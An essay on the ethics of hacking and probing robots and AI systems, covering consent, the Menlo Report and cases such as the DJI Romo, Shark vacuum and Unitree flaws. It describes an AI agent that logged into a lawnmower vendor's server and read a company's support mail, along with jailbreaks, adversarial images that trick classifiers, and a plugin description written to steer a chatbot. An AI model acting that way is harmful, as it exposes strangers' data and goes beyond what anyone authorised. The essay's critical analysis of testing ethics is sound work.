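# The Ethics of Hacking and Probing Robots and AI Systems

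## What counts as testing, and who can permit it

Security testing is the practice of attacking a computer system to find its flaws before a criminal does. Companies hire people to do this to their own networks, and academics and hobbyists do it to other people's products, with or without an invitation. Robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now among the targets. A household robot is a computer that has wheels and often a camera, and it usually exchanges data with its maker's servers. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that has learned from large amounts of data, and most people use it over the internet without having a copy. Flaws in either can expose private information, and flaws in a robot can also cause it to move. Since a tester uses much the same methods as a thief, the ethics of testing depend largely on who gave permission and on how the test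 affects people who did not.

### A camera robot in a shared flat

In an invented case, Ruth shares a flat with two other people and buys a small robot with a camera to check on the cat while she is at work. The robot's maker, the vendor, runs the servers that receive the video and rents them from a cloud provider. Ruth wonders whether a stranger could watch the video. One evening she opens the robot, studies its software and finds a digital key. She tries the key on the vendor's server and gets a list of recordings, some from other people's homes.

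Ruth wants to know whether her robot is safe. The vendor wants to keep its servers running and its reputation intact. The cloud provider hosts many other businesses and can't easily tell a curious customer from an attacker. Ruth can now see into the living rooms of the vendor's other customers, who have never heard of her. Her own recordings also show her flatmates and their guests, even if they dislike the robot.

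Buying the robot settles only part of the question of who can permit testing. Ruth owns the machine and bears the loss if she wrecks it, but she does not own the servers, even if she finds a key to them inside her robot. The vendor could let her try the server, but the recordings on it show people who agreed, at most, to let the vendor store their video. Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, point out that research on one connected device can expose "a network of associated persons" as well as its owner. Their example is a smartphone, which holds contact lists, family photographs and location records. They also sort the people concerned by their relation to the harm. Ruth's flatmates and the other customers would be primary stakeholders, because they ultimately bear the effects, and the cloud provider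 would be a secondary stakeholder, because it is an intermediary. The key stakeholders, who can make the work succeed or fail, are Ruth, the vendor and any criminal who might read what she publishes.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a guide to the ethics of computer research, states that one person's consent does not imply consent from other members of a group, so Ruth cannot agree for her flatmates. The report does allow the owner of a network or platform to consent for its customers where a researcher has no practicable way to ask each of them. This makes sense for a study of traffic from millions of users, but it gives Ruth only weak justification, because a vendor has its own reasons to permit or refuse a test, and a dinner guest who walks past the camera has no contract with the vendor.

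Someone testing an AI model over the internet starts with even fewer rights. Suppose Ruth wants to test the chatbot on a shop's website. She owns no part of it. The shop runs the site, but another company may have built the model, a third may own the computers, and the same database may hold other shoppers' conversations. Ruth can use the chat page only as the terms of service allow.

Querying a model can also expose personal information in its training data. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical European drug company that trains a model to help doctors choose the right dose. An employee in the United States, who has access to the model, queries it systematically until he reconstructs the training data, including personal information. The company allowed him to use the model, but neither the company nor the people in the data agreed to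 the reconstruction.

### Permission and its limits

A white-hat researcher is someone who looks for security flaws so that they can be fixed. The term refers only to purpose, so Ruth is a white-hat researcher whether or not anyone gave her permission to test. Authorisation is permission to test, from someone entitled to give it. Its scope is the set of systems and actions it covers. A third party is anyone the test affects other than the tester and the person who authorised it.

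In a penetration test, the owner of a system agrees to an attempted break-in to learn what an attacker could do. According to *Penetration Testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), these tests often involve real attacks on live systems and data, with the tools that actual attackers use. Most look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. Mistakes on live systems can do real damage, so professionals agree on limits beforehand. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* describes these limits as detailed guidelines that also authorize the team to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission.

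A tester can exceed the scope of a test by accident. Macnish and van der Ham (2020), in *Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice*, describe a tester who explores a weakness in one network and ends up in a connected network that belongs to someone else and contains personal data. The first owner's permission does not cover the second network.

A test can also have permission from one affected party but not from others. In 2009 the BBC technology programme *Click* bought the use of a botnet, a collection of infected computers that a criminal can control remotely. As Bailey and colleagues recount, the programme had a website's permission to flood it with traffic, but the traffic came from the computers of people who had not agreed to any of this. The BBC also left messages on those computers and disabled the malicious software. A law firm said that this probably broke British law, while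 the BBC cited a powerful public interest in showing how easily anyone could obtain such a tool.

Red teaming, a broader activity, means acting as an adversary to find a system's failures, which for AI include harmful outputs as well as break-ins. A red team may spend weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot without attacking the server it runs on. Red teams often use jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

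### Breaking in and tricking

Lawyers disagree about whether to call a jailbreak hacking. Calo and colleagues start from the usual meaning of the word, unauthorised access to a protected system, though they acknowledge an older one, the deep exploration of computers without malice. But an attacker can manipulate a model without breaking into the computer or changing its code, by choosing an input that the model will misread. Three of them had shown that someone with knowledge of an image classifier, the kind of model a driverless car might use to recognise signs, could make it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In Ruth's flat, using the key on the vendor's server is breaking in, while holding up a printed pattern so that the robot mistakes a flatmate for a chair is tricking it.

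In a similar American case, a man discovered that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a particular order made it declare him the winner. The court declined to treat this as hacking because he had not bypassed any security measure.

The distinction helps describe what a tester did but is a poor guide to how much harm she caused. Calo and colleagues compare someone who alters a stop sign with someone who wears make-up to defeat facial recognition. Both use similar technical principles, but the first may cause a crash, while the second may only want privacy. The employee with the dosing model also obtained private data without breaking into anything.

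Calo returned to the question at a panel in May 2024, transcribed in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024). He warned that if tricking counted as hacking, a traveller who wore such make-up at an airport could be guilty of an offence. He wanted lawmakers to revisit the definition and expressly protect researchers, without letting companies escape blame for products that are too easy to fool. Cindy Cohn, a lawyer with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, would place tricking outside hacking altogether. Calo asked whether she would want to defend a youth who altered a stop sign and caused a pile-up. She answered that there are other ways to make that illegal. This seems right as far as it goes. The wrong lies in causing the pile-up, and it would be just as serious if the youth had hacked into the cars instead.

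The line is also harder to draw when companies connect models to other software. At the same panel, the computer scientist Franziska Roesner discussed a ChatGPT add-on whose description, written partly in capital letters, included an instruction for the model to use it for every travel query. Wording like this can affect which program receives a user's request. Where a model can open files or send messages, a tester who tricks it may also gain access to the computer system it is connected to.

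Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, another panellist, described security research as using a system in a way its makers do not want, to reveal facts they do not want known. This description is accurate and explains why companies often resent the research, but it could also apply to blackmail. Good-faith research is limited to testing that aims to improve security or safety and that the tester designs to avoid harm.

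A tester who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. In coordinated disclosure, she tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. In full disclosure, she publishes the flaw immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Some vendors offer a bug bounty, a reward for flaws reported under published rules, and those rules can also authorise testing by people who follow them.

### The Menlo Report

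According to *Four principles*, in the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Menlo project in response to ethical failures by computer security researchers and because older rules were hard to apply to digital research. Those rules are based on the Belmont Report of 1979, the standard American guide to the ethics of medical and behavioural studies.

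The rules apply to "human subjects", which the regulations define as living individuals about whom a researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with them, or obtains identifiable private information. Someone who tests the controls of a power station may do neither, and could still cut off power to a hospital. *The Menlo Report* therefore asks whether research has "human-harming potential", whatever its formal subject. Speed and scale also matter. As Bailey and colleagues explain, a researcher who draws blood meets each participant, typically deals with hundreds or thousands of them, and has time to stop if something goes wrong. A computer experiment, however, can affect millions of devices in seconds, and the researcher may never learn who was using them.

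*The Menlo Report* keeps the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth. The first is respect for persons, which requires that people take part in research voluntarily and with informed consent. The researcher tells them what the study involves, they understand it, and they can refuse. The principle also covers people who are not targets of the research but are affected by it, such as Ruth's flatmates. A research ethics board, the committee that reviews studies before they begin, can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, and the study would not be feasible otherwise. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform people afterwards.

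Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing probable benefits against probable harms for everyone concerned. Researchers need not remove all risk, but they should prepare for the worst case, for instance with a list of people to contact. Bailey and colleagues describe a University of Washington team that ran live botnet software to study it. The team saw that a criminal could use its machines to harm outsiders through commands that looked harmless, and it stopped much of the work. This protected third parties but gave up knowledge that might have helped to defend them later.

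Justice is about who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Researchers should not choose a group to test merely because it is convenient. The principle also applies to publication, since attackers may exploit a published flaw before the vendor can fix it, and users bear the harm.

The added principle is respect for law and public interest. Researchers should find out which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. Where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers must justify their choice ethically and accept responsibility for the consequences.

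### Why ethics boards often miss this work

Three years after the Menlo principles appeared, the computer scientists Burnett and Feamster published Encore, a tool for measuring internet censorship. Macnish and van der Ham use it to show how a board can overlook an obvious risk. Cooperating websites sent a small script to their visitors' computers without the visitors' knowledge. The script tried to reach sites that a government might block, then reported whether it had succeeded. The researchers collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including Iran and Saudi Arabia. In some of these countries, trying to open a banned page can draw the attention of the security services.

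Review boards at two American universities declined to formally review the project, saying that it did not collect personally identifiable information and was not human subjects research. The conference that accepted the paper printed a warning above it.

Burnett and Feamster tried to reduce the danger by limiting the script to less contentious sites such as Facebook and YouTube. They argued that asking for consent would mean explaining technical ideas across many languages, and that it might increase the risk, because people who had agreed could no longer plausibly deny knowledge. Macnish and van der Ham reply that medical researchers routinely explain complicated risks across languages, and that the purpose of consent is to let people decide for themselves. The point about deniability has some force, since a dissident who has signed a form is worse off under questioning than one who knew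 nothing. But the conference's reviewers thought most users under censorship would be unlikely to agree, and it is hard to defend a study that depends on not asking them.

Part of the trouble is that board members tend to know ethics or computer science but seldom both. Macnish and van der Ham cite research on 700 boards, many of which did not know what to regard as potentially harmful in this field. They also cite a study of 115 computer science courses that taught some ethics, only 19 of which specifically addressed cybersecurity. They knew of only a handful of university boards with a policy on disclosing flaws.

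Researchers outside universities usually have no review board to ask for permission. In 2016 the security group MedSec bought pacemakers and home heart monitors made by St. Jude Medical and said it had found flaws that an attacker could use to influence the pacemakers. Without telling the manufacturer, it joined an investment firm in betting against St. Jude's shares, then published partial details. Its chief executive said that St. Jude had been slow to fix earlier flaws and that going public this way was the fastest route to safer products. Independent researchers later confirmed some of the flaws, and in 2017 the US regulator recalled 465,000 pacemakers. MedSec was right about the danger, but patients heard of it from people who stood to profit from their alarm, before the manufacturer could respond.

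Macnish and van der Ham consider the Menlo principles a helpful start, but find them very broad and not always clear on disclosure. They would like a code of conduct backed by sanctions, like the one that lets the medical profession strike off a doctor.

### Five questions for every case

Until such a code exists, a reader can get a long way with some plain questions about the facts.

1. Who agreed to the test? The answer should name the person who gave authorisation, show that they were entitled to give it, and compare its scope with what the tester did. In Ruth's case only Ruth agreed, and she could speak only for the robot.
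2. Whom did the test expose? This includes flatmates, other customers, passers-by and people whose details are in a model's training data.
3. What did the tester touch? Studying one's own machine differs from entering a server, and seeing a list of recordings differs from playing or copying them.
4. Whom did the tester tell, and when? Ruth might write to the vendor that night or post the key online. The other customers would want to know as well, though she may have no way to reach them.
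5. What did the vendor repair? It might cancel Ruth's key and leave the same flaw in every other robot it has sold.

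## Home robots: testing your own machine and reaching other people's

Testers have found real flaws much like Ruth's. Between December 2025 and July 2026, three investigations began with robots in the testers' possession and ended on servers that held strangers' data. An engineer in Barcelona started with his new DJI vacuum, an anonymous researcher with two Shark vacuums, and a Spanish robot security company with a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner.

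Home robots like these often send a steady stream of short messages to the vendor's server, and the owner's phone app sends commands back through it, so the owner can start the vacuum from work. Each robot or app identifies itself with a digital key, and the server should limit that key to one household's robots. DJI's and Shark's servers did not, so a person who extracted the key from one robot could reach a great many others.

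A tester can prove this kind of flaw with two robots of their own. If the key from one gives access to the other, the server has failed to keep them separate. The tester could then count other people's robots, read what they send or give them commands. This may show how serious the flaw is, but it also involves people who don't know about the test.

### One login and nearly 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his Romo with a PlayStation controller. The Romo, made by the Chinese drone company DJI, is a robot vacuum with a camera and a microphone. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed*, he used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted the private token that gave him access to his own robot's data. When his app used the token to connect, thousands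 of other people's robots responded too.

Azdoufal demonstrated this to The Verge's reporter on 10 February 2026. In nine minutes, his laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. The messages included each robot's serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. He could also produce floor plans of the homes and use the robots' internet addresses to find their rough locations.

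Some later reports said he had gained access to 7,000 live camera feeds, but that is the number he could have opened. According to The Verge, he viewed his own robot's video without entering its security PIN, then walked into his living room and waved at the camera. He said he had also tried the camera and microphone access with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, an executive at a French IT firm, used a limited version of the app to watch video from his own Romo. The Verge did not report that anyone viewed video from a stranger's home.

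The reporter at first suspected that the AI assistant had invented the robots, so he asked a colleague, Thomas Ricker, for the serial number of a Romo Ricker had just reviewed. With only that number, Azdoufal could see that the robot was cleaning the living room and had 80 per cent of its battery left. Within minutes he had a floor plan of Ricker's home, with the right shape and size for each room. Ricker had agreed to this but, like Ruth, he could not consent on behalf of anyone he might live with.

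The first message from a robot that was not Azdoufal's was enough to reveal the flaw. Ricker's robot then showed how much an intruder could learn about one home. Cataloguing thousands more showed how widespread the flaw was, but it also meant collecting details of strangers' rooms and whereabouts. Azdoufal told The Verge that he had not exposed any sensitive data, but he had still gathered some.

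The best argument for the demonstration is the statement a DJI spokesperson sent The Verge about half an hour before it began, which said the issue "was resolved last week". By then DJI had blocked access to other robots' cameras and microphones, and Azdoufal could no longer drive those robots, but he could still get their maps and status messages. DJI later explained that its first patch, on 8 February, had not reached all of its servers, and that a second, on 10 February, had completed the fix. By Wednesday morning the app could not find any robots, even Azdoufal's own.

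Ricker's robot alone would have been enough to show that DJI's statement was wrong. Testing more than one still had some value, because a robot connected to a repaired server might have made the whole system seem safe. A few more volunteers would have reduced that risk, and Azdoufal already had a friend and Dambricourt to ask.

It is harder to establish who found the flaw first. DJI says that an internal review identified it in late January and that repairs began immediately, but outsiders can't check what the review found. The Verge reports that Azdoufal and its own reporter had both told DJI about the vulnerabilities before the demonstration, but gives no date for Azdoufal's first message. Popular Science gives a simpler version, in which Azdoufal told The Verge and The Verge told DJI. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw on its own, and complains that it never answered his emails and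 sent only robotic replies on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer receives $30,000 for exposing a vulnerability affecting 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners*, DJI later credited two independent researchers with identifying the same problem.

DJI agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries but did not specify which. He had reported others, including a way to view a Romo's video without its PIN. DJI fixed that flaw in late February and said a full update might take up to a month, according to bzh.life's *Компанія DJI виплатила $30 тисяч інженеру* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Verge's later reporting.

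The reward is surprising because Azdoufal posted about his findings on X as he went and admitted that he did not follow the rules. He said that people stick to bug bounty programmes for the money, while he only wanted the flaw fixed. He also said that following the rules to the end would probably have left it open for longer. He may be right, but if DJI did find the flaw in January, it was already working on a repair. Other testers can't tell from the payment whether DJI approved of his methods or simply valued what he found. The company has at least seen that customers care about privacy. Campbell (2026), in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*, reported that DJI launched the Romo 2 in September 2026 with an emphasis on data privacy.

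### A second vacuum bought as a target

A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart his own Shark vacuum and copied its certificate, the digital key that identified it to the cloud service, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026). The vendor, SharkNinja, rents that service from Amazon. The certificate should have worked only for his vacuum, but it let its holder read messages from other Shark vacuums and send them commands across an entire Amazon region, the area served by one cluster of Amazon's data centres.

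To find out what an attacker could do with this, tokay0 bought a second Shark vacuum, a different model, purely as a target. He used the first vacuum's certificate to run commands on the second, then watched live video from its camera as it drove around. An attacker could also have taken the map of the house and the Wi-Fi password.

This test was well designed because it demonstrated the flaw's most alarming consequence without taking over anyone else's robots. An attacker could also take over the second vacuum, but could not use its certificate to reach others because SharkNinja had correctly limited that certificate. From this, tokay0 concluded that the company had corrected the certificates on newer vacuums without replacing those on older ones.

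A vendor might object that two robots belonging to the same person are supposed to share access. The tester could answer this by registering them to separate accounts or borrowing a friend's robot, without needing a stranger's.

But tokay0 also watched the traffic in one Amazon region for 24 hours, which the news site CyberInsider puts at more than 10.5 million messages. He counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices, or 44 per cent, gave a response that he took to confirm they could run remote commands. He did not claim to have tested or compromised these devices, and he thought the true number at risk was probably higher. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that it was hard to estimate how many devices were affected.

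The reports conflict, so it is unclear whether tokay0 sent the vacuums a command or only listened to them. The Hacker News describes devices that he observed replying, which he could have done just by listening. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* says that they "replied to a command probe", which suggests that someone sent them one. If tokay0 sent it, he ran something, however harmless, on hundreds of thousands of machines in other people's homes. If he only recorded replies to ordinary traffic, he did not interfere with the vacuums, though he still received messages their owners never meant him to have.

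Listening also has risks. According to CyberInsider, an attacker who exploited the flaw would need to know or guess a vacuum's serial number, so a list of 1.5 million serial numbers would have been very useful to a criminal while the flaw remained open. Anyone who makes such a list should protect it, and delete it once the counting is finished.

The public learned from the count that the problem extended to a large part of Shark's customer base, which two vacuums could not have shown. But SharkNinja could have found this out itself by reading its own settings and looking up how many vacuums they covered, without anyone listening to its customers' machines for a day. Amazon offers its business customers an automatic check that flags this kind of excessive permission and rates it as critical.

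### Four months of waiting

SharkNinja had also published a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The company treats research as authorised if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to comply with the policy, and promises not to take legal action. It offers no reward. Researchers may use a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it exists. Once they have confirmed it, or if they come across any sensitive data, they must stop testing and notify the company immediately.

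The test on the second vacuum fits the purpose of these rules, though perhaps not their wording. The rules forbid researchers to use a flaw to "pivot to other systems", and this flaw was the ability to get from one vacuum to another. A researcher who followed that rule to the letter could report that his certificate looked too powerful but could not try it on a second vacuum, even one he had paid for. The day of counting is much harder to defend, because the policy lets researchers only confirm that a flaw is present, and a count measures how far it extends.

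By tokay0's account, he contacted SharkNinja on 1 March and sent details on 11 March. The company acknowledged them the next day and told him on 27 April that they were under review. On 3 July it said it would give him a confirmed completion date by 10 July. According to Tom's Hardware, he received no date. tokay0 also says the company played down the flaw's severity and questioned whether it deserved a CVE number, the public catalogue number for a known security flaw. If he counted the vacuums to answer those doubts, he had a better reason than curiosity.

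He published on 13 July, while the flaw was still open. This put customers at some risk, since they could do little except disconnect their vacuums from Wi-Fi or switch off remote control. He seems to have held something back, since the security newsletter it4sec called the disclosure partial and said the full working demonstration was not yet available (*Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them*). SharkNinja repaired the flaw on 20 July, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). The next day the company told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability".

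SharkNinja had the private report for more than four months before it acted, one week after the report became public. Publication probably hastened the repair, although the company had already said it was close to setting a date. It had less excuse for delay than most vendors because it could make the whole repair on its own servers, without customers installing anything. DJI's premature announcement in February is a good reason to test a claim of repair, and tokay0's two vacuums would be enough to test this one.

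### An AI agent on a lawnmower company's server

The Spanish company Alias Robotics went further into its targets' systems than either vacuum owner. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that they had tested three consumer robots using an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out a series of actions. Given only each product's name, the agent looked for ways in and tried them. Human operators supervised it and stepped in for safety reasons when the tests spread to the vendors' cloud systems. The team tried to contact the manufacturers after the tests, which suggests that none had agreed to them beforehand.

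The first robot was a Hookii lawnmower. The agent found that anyone on the same local network could take complete control of the mower, and that the mower held login details for Hookii's message server. The mower sent its location unencrypted every 30 seconds and stored camera images and 456 megabytes of three-dimensional maps of the property. The researchers found no setting that let the owner refuse the data collection. They could have reported all of this without looking at anyone else's mower.

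The agent then logged in to the server as an administrator, using a default login that Hookii had never changed. It listed 267 connected robots with their internet addresses, and the researchers say they confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. They do not specify whether any stranger's mower received a command during the test.

By this point they had proved more than enough, because an administrator's login that works for an outsider is a serious flaw even if nobody opens the customer list. Looking at the list did support their finding that every Hookii mower used the same login details. But a second mower of their own could also have provided evidence of that, and it would have been a safe target for a command. Commanding a customer's mower can be dangerous because it has blades and a tester in an office can't see whether a child is standing beside it.

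The team learned from the server's records, which it could hardly have seen from outside, that an external client had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes of data. The paper does not establish whether this was an intruder or someone with a legitimate reason to be there. Hookii's customers would certainly want to know about the connection, but Hookii had access to the same records, and a prompt report that outsiders could log in would have given the company good reason to check them.

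The tests on the third robot, a window cleaner made by HOBOT, were mostly limited to the team's own machine. The team sent it movement and spray commands over Bluetooth and wrote harmless test data to the part of the robot that accepts new software. This was enough to conclude that someone nearby might be able to switch off the suction while the robot was attached to a window. But even in these tests, the agent received technical information about another company's air conditioner while querying the cloud service that HOBOT uses. The researchers could not reproduce this.

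### Reading a company's mail

Hypershell's exoskeleton is a motorised frame that helps a person walk. The team examined the exoskeleton and its phone app and found that anyone within Bluetooth range could connect to the device and send it commands, including commands to the motors. This is the most dangerous of the team's findings about the exoskeleton.

The app also contained passwords and access codes for several of Hypershell's internal systems. The researchers used one set to enter a support mailbox and fetch the 20 most recent emails, and another to reach a database of at least 64 customer support tickets, which contained email addresses and photographs of devices. They also found login details for the company's main databases but did not try them.

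They used information about the mailbox as a whole to estimate that it held about 3,300 messages, without opening most of them. They therefore did not need to fetch any emails to show the scale of the problem, and logging in had already shown that the password worked. The contents did add some evidence of severity, because they included recovery codes for the company's PayPal and Shopify accounts. But a competent vendor can understand what an intruder might find in its mail without seeing the messages, and the customers who had written in for help had not agreed to share theirs with a security company.

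The paper lists the untested databases as a serious exposure and says that nobody tried to log in to them. The lack of a login test weakens the finding very little, because Hypershell would have to change those passwords whether or not a researcher had used them, and readers can see what is known and what is only likely.

The paper also states that "specific exploitation details are withheld pending patches". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which prints server addresses, login details and the form of some commands, and explains how they fit together. The researchers may have left out their finished attack programs, but a capable reader would have much of what they needed to write new ones. Hypershell had told the researchers it was not accepting vulnerability reports, so patches may have been a long way off. Meanwhile, the risk fell on people who had bought a mower or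 an exoskeleton and were unlikely to read a paper about it.

Alias sells a security product for robots, the Robot Immune System, and the paper argues that such defences must evolve to include AI. The company therefore benefits if readers are alarmed, which is a reason to read the broader claims carefully, though the flaws are no less real. The paper's summary says that the agent found 38 flaws that would once have taken months of specialised research. Later, the researchers put the agent's total time at about seven hours and estimate that experts would have needed 33. They also mention that a separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. These figures suggest that the agent saved time, but they do not support the claim that the work would once have taken months.

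### How much access is enough

People who defend going further usually argue that vendors dismiss a flaw until someone shows how far it reaches, and there is good evidence that they do. Even after the demonstration to The Verge, DJI described a "theoretical potential" for outsiders to see live video, and said that nearly all the activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices. According to tokay0, SharkNinja played down his report. Yarbo, another maker of robot lawnmowers, claimed that only authorised employees had remote access to its machines. The Verge's *Yarbo robot lawn mower hack company update security promise* (2026) says that the site's earlier story had proved this untrue. The danger to owners is also real. In 2024 intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse.

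But a tester can answer most of these denials without involving strangers, obtaining a list of customers or looking at their data. If a vendor calls an attack theoretical, the tester can carry it out on a robot whose owner has agreed, as tokay0 did with his second vacuum. If the vendor claims to have fixed the flaw, he can repeat the test. If it claims that only its employees can get in, a single login by an outsider disproves this.

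A test on two robots can't refute the claim that only a few are affected. The tester should first ask the vendor, which already has the records, to count the affected robots, and should say in his report that he has not counted them himself. If the vendor refuses or gives an answer that is hard to believe, it becomes easier to justify the tester doing a short count, which should last minutes rather than a day. Azdoufal's laptop found 6,700 devices in nine minutes, and nobody would have taken the flaw less seriously if it had found 2,000. The tester should also keep as little as possible of what the messages contain.

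Reading strangers' emails or opening their video is much harder to justify. Doing so shows what the data looks like, which testers can nearly always show with their own data. Sending a command to a stranger's robot is worse still, because it could hurt someone.

A researcher could fairly object to the cost of a second robot. The Romo sells for around $2,000, and a hobbyist who has just bought one is unlikely to buy another to improve DJI's security. He can look for a volunteer, as Azdoufal did, but this means telling more people about an unpatched flaw. Vendors could help by lending test machines or setting up dummy accounts that researchers may safely break into.

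Vendors could also write clearer rules. Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* recommends that a vendor's policy explain how to submit a report and how long a reply should take. Explaining what the vendor will accept as proof would be just as useful. SharkNinja's policy limits testers to what is necessary to confirm a flaw, but a researcher who expects the company to doubt him may sincerely believe that he needs a million serial numbers. If the company promised in its policy to accept a demonstration on two of the tester's own vacuums and then count the other affected machines itself, he would have little reason to count them.

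Such rules matter more now that people without security training can reach other people's robots. Azdoufal is not a security professional, and he says he reached strangers' robots only because he was trying to drive his own. He deserves little blame for the first messages that arrived, but connecting again to show a reporter was deliberate. A tester who does the same should decide beforehand whose robots he will look at and when he will disconnect. The tester may also need a lawyer, because a court might not accept that a key from his own vacuum gave him any right to use the vendor's server.

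## Humanoid robots: reporting flaws when the maker may not answer

A tester who breaks into his own robot may learn how to break into other people's. If he reports the flaw and the vendor fixes it, owners are safer. If the vendor ignores him, he can keep the flaw secret, which leaves owners at risk, or publish details that criminals could use. Researchers have repeatedly faced this decision with the company Unitree and have made different choices.

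The Chinese company Unitree sells robot dogs and humanoids at prices universities and some hobbyists can afford. Its G1 humanoid costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw Unitree had not repaired that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take over a G1 and several other models. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, another way to take over a G1 by Bluetooth, but by then Unitree had closed the easiest route and paid him a bounty.

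### The steps of coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher finds out where the vendor takes reports and sends a description of the flaw, with enough evidence for the vendor's engineers to reproduce it. The vendor acknowledges the report and either confirms or disputes the flaw. The two then agree on a deadline for publication, or the researcher sets one. Until that date, the researcher keeps the details private while the vendor writes a fix, which the researcher may test before customers receive it. Publication follows, usually with a CVE number so that owners can tell which flaw a patch repairs.

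Without a deadline for publishing a flaw, a vendor can postpone the repair indefinitely while its customers remain unaware of the problem. Alias Robotics, which later ran the lawnmower tests, notifies vendors of a flaw immediately and publishes it after 90 days, or sooner if a fix comes out, according to its paper *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*. The company took this policy from Google and urges other researchers to adopt deadlines. Alias says that most robot vendors ignore security flaws completely, and that pressure to repair them faster leaves criminals less time to exploit them.

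Open Robotics receives reports of flaws because it maintains the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that many robots run on. In *REP 2006*, it promises not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in ROS in good faith, and to tell them once it has approved a fix. It forbids testing on working robots without the consent of the owner or operator, because someone could get hurt. Alias's policy, by contrast, limits how long a vendor can leave owners exposed. Alias's access to the lawnmower company's server would be hard to reconcile with the consent rule if that rule had applied there.

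If the vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can take the report to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. A coordinator tries other contacts at the company, which helps if the researcher's emails have only reached a sales department. It also passes on the technical details and alerts other vendors whose products share the flaw. If the vendor still does nothing, the coordinator can publish a warning, which owners may take more seriously than a post by someone they don't know.

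Spain's national cyber security agency, INCIBE, has published a warning about the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces and security teams. According to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), three Spanish researchers found that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras and steer it without logging in. Other flaws let an attacker join the operator's session unnoticed, or cut the operator off and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix from the vendor, Ghost Robotics. An army that reads the warning can at least restrict access to the robot's network or stop using the robot.

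### Four months of emails

Makris found the UniPwn flaw on 14 April 2025, and by 25 April a colleague, Konstantin Severov, had a working attack. Unitree's robots use Bluetooth to receive their owner's Wi-Fi name and password. Makris and Finisterre (2025) explain in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* that every robot protected these messages with the same digital key, and that an attacker could hide commands in them. The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An infected robot could also find and infect others nearby without human help.

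Finisterre approached Unitree on 14 May through LinkedIn, a public page for reporting software problems and an email to more than a dozen addresses, including sales, marketing and human resources. The email's subject line began "First, and last attempt". Unitree replied quickly and raised the possibility of a future bounty programme. After two weeks of discussion, the company created an email address for security reports.

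Finisterre offered to demonstrate the flaw in person or to use a robot on loan from the company. Unitree refused both. In June it sent a link to a patch for an older robot, the Go1, and asked for more time. Meanwhile, the researchers pressed Unitree about whether it was hiding its use of other people's code, a separate dispute that is unlikely to have helped. On 20 July Unitree acknowledged that the G1 had known vulnerabilities and said that fixes would take "quarters or years". It also said it planned a website for security reports. The researchers heard nothing more after 25 July, when Unitree began advertising a new humanoid.

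Makris and Finisterre say Unitree gave no acknowledgement and no timetable for a repair. The complaint about the timetable is fair, but their own dated entries include several replies and one clear acknowledgement. The entries list no message giving Unitree the technical details. They may have sent them, since Makris mentions several emails to the security and support addresses and says that Unitree kept removing him from the conversation. But if they held the details back until Unitree agreed to a demonstration, they made a mistake, because a written report had no downside for them and would have left the company without an excuse.

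Makris posted the shared key on X in July, and the researchers published the rest on 20 September, 129 days after the first contact. Alias's 90-day period had ended on 12 August if Finisterre's first email counts as the report, but it may never have begun if a vendor must first have the details.

### What they released and why

The researchers released a full explanation and a program that could find vulnerable robots nearby and attack them. Makris told IEEE Spectrum, in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), that they had published a simple attack that reboots the robot as a proof of concept. A reboot is a good demonstration because it shows complete control without spying on anyone. But the program also included a command for opening the robot to remote login, and it accepted any other command the user wrote. The researchers asked people not to use it on devices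 they did not own, but that request won't stop people with bad intentions. They described how infection could spread between robots, but did not list a self-spreading program among the things they released.

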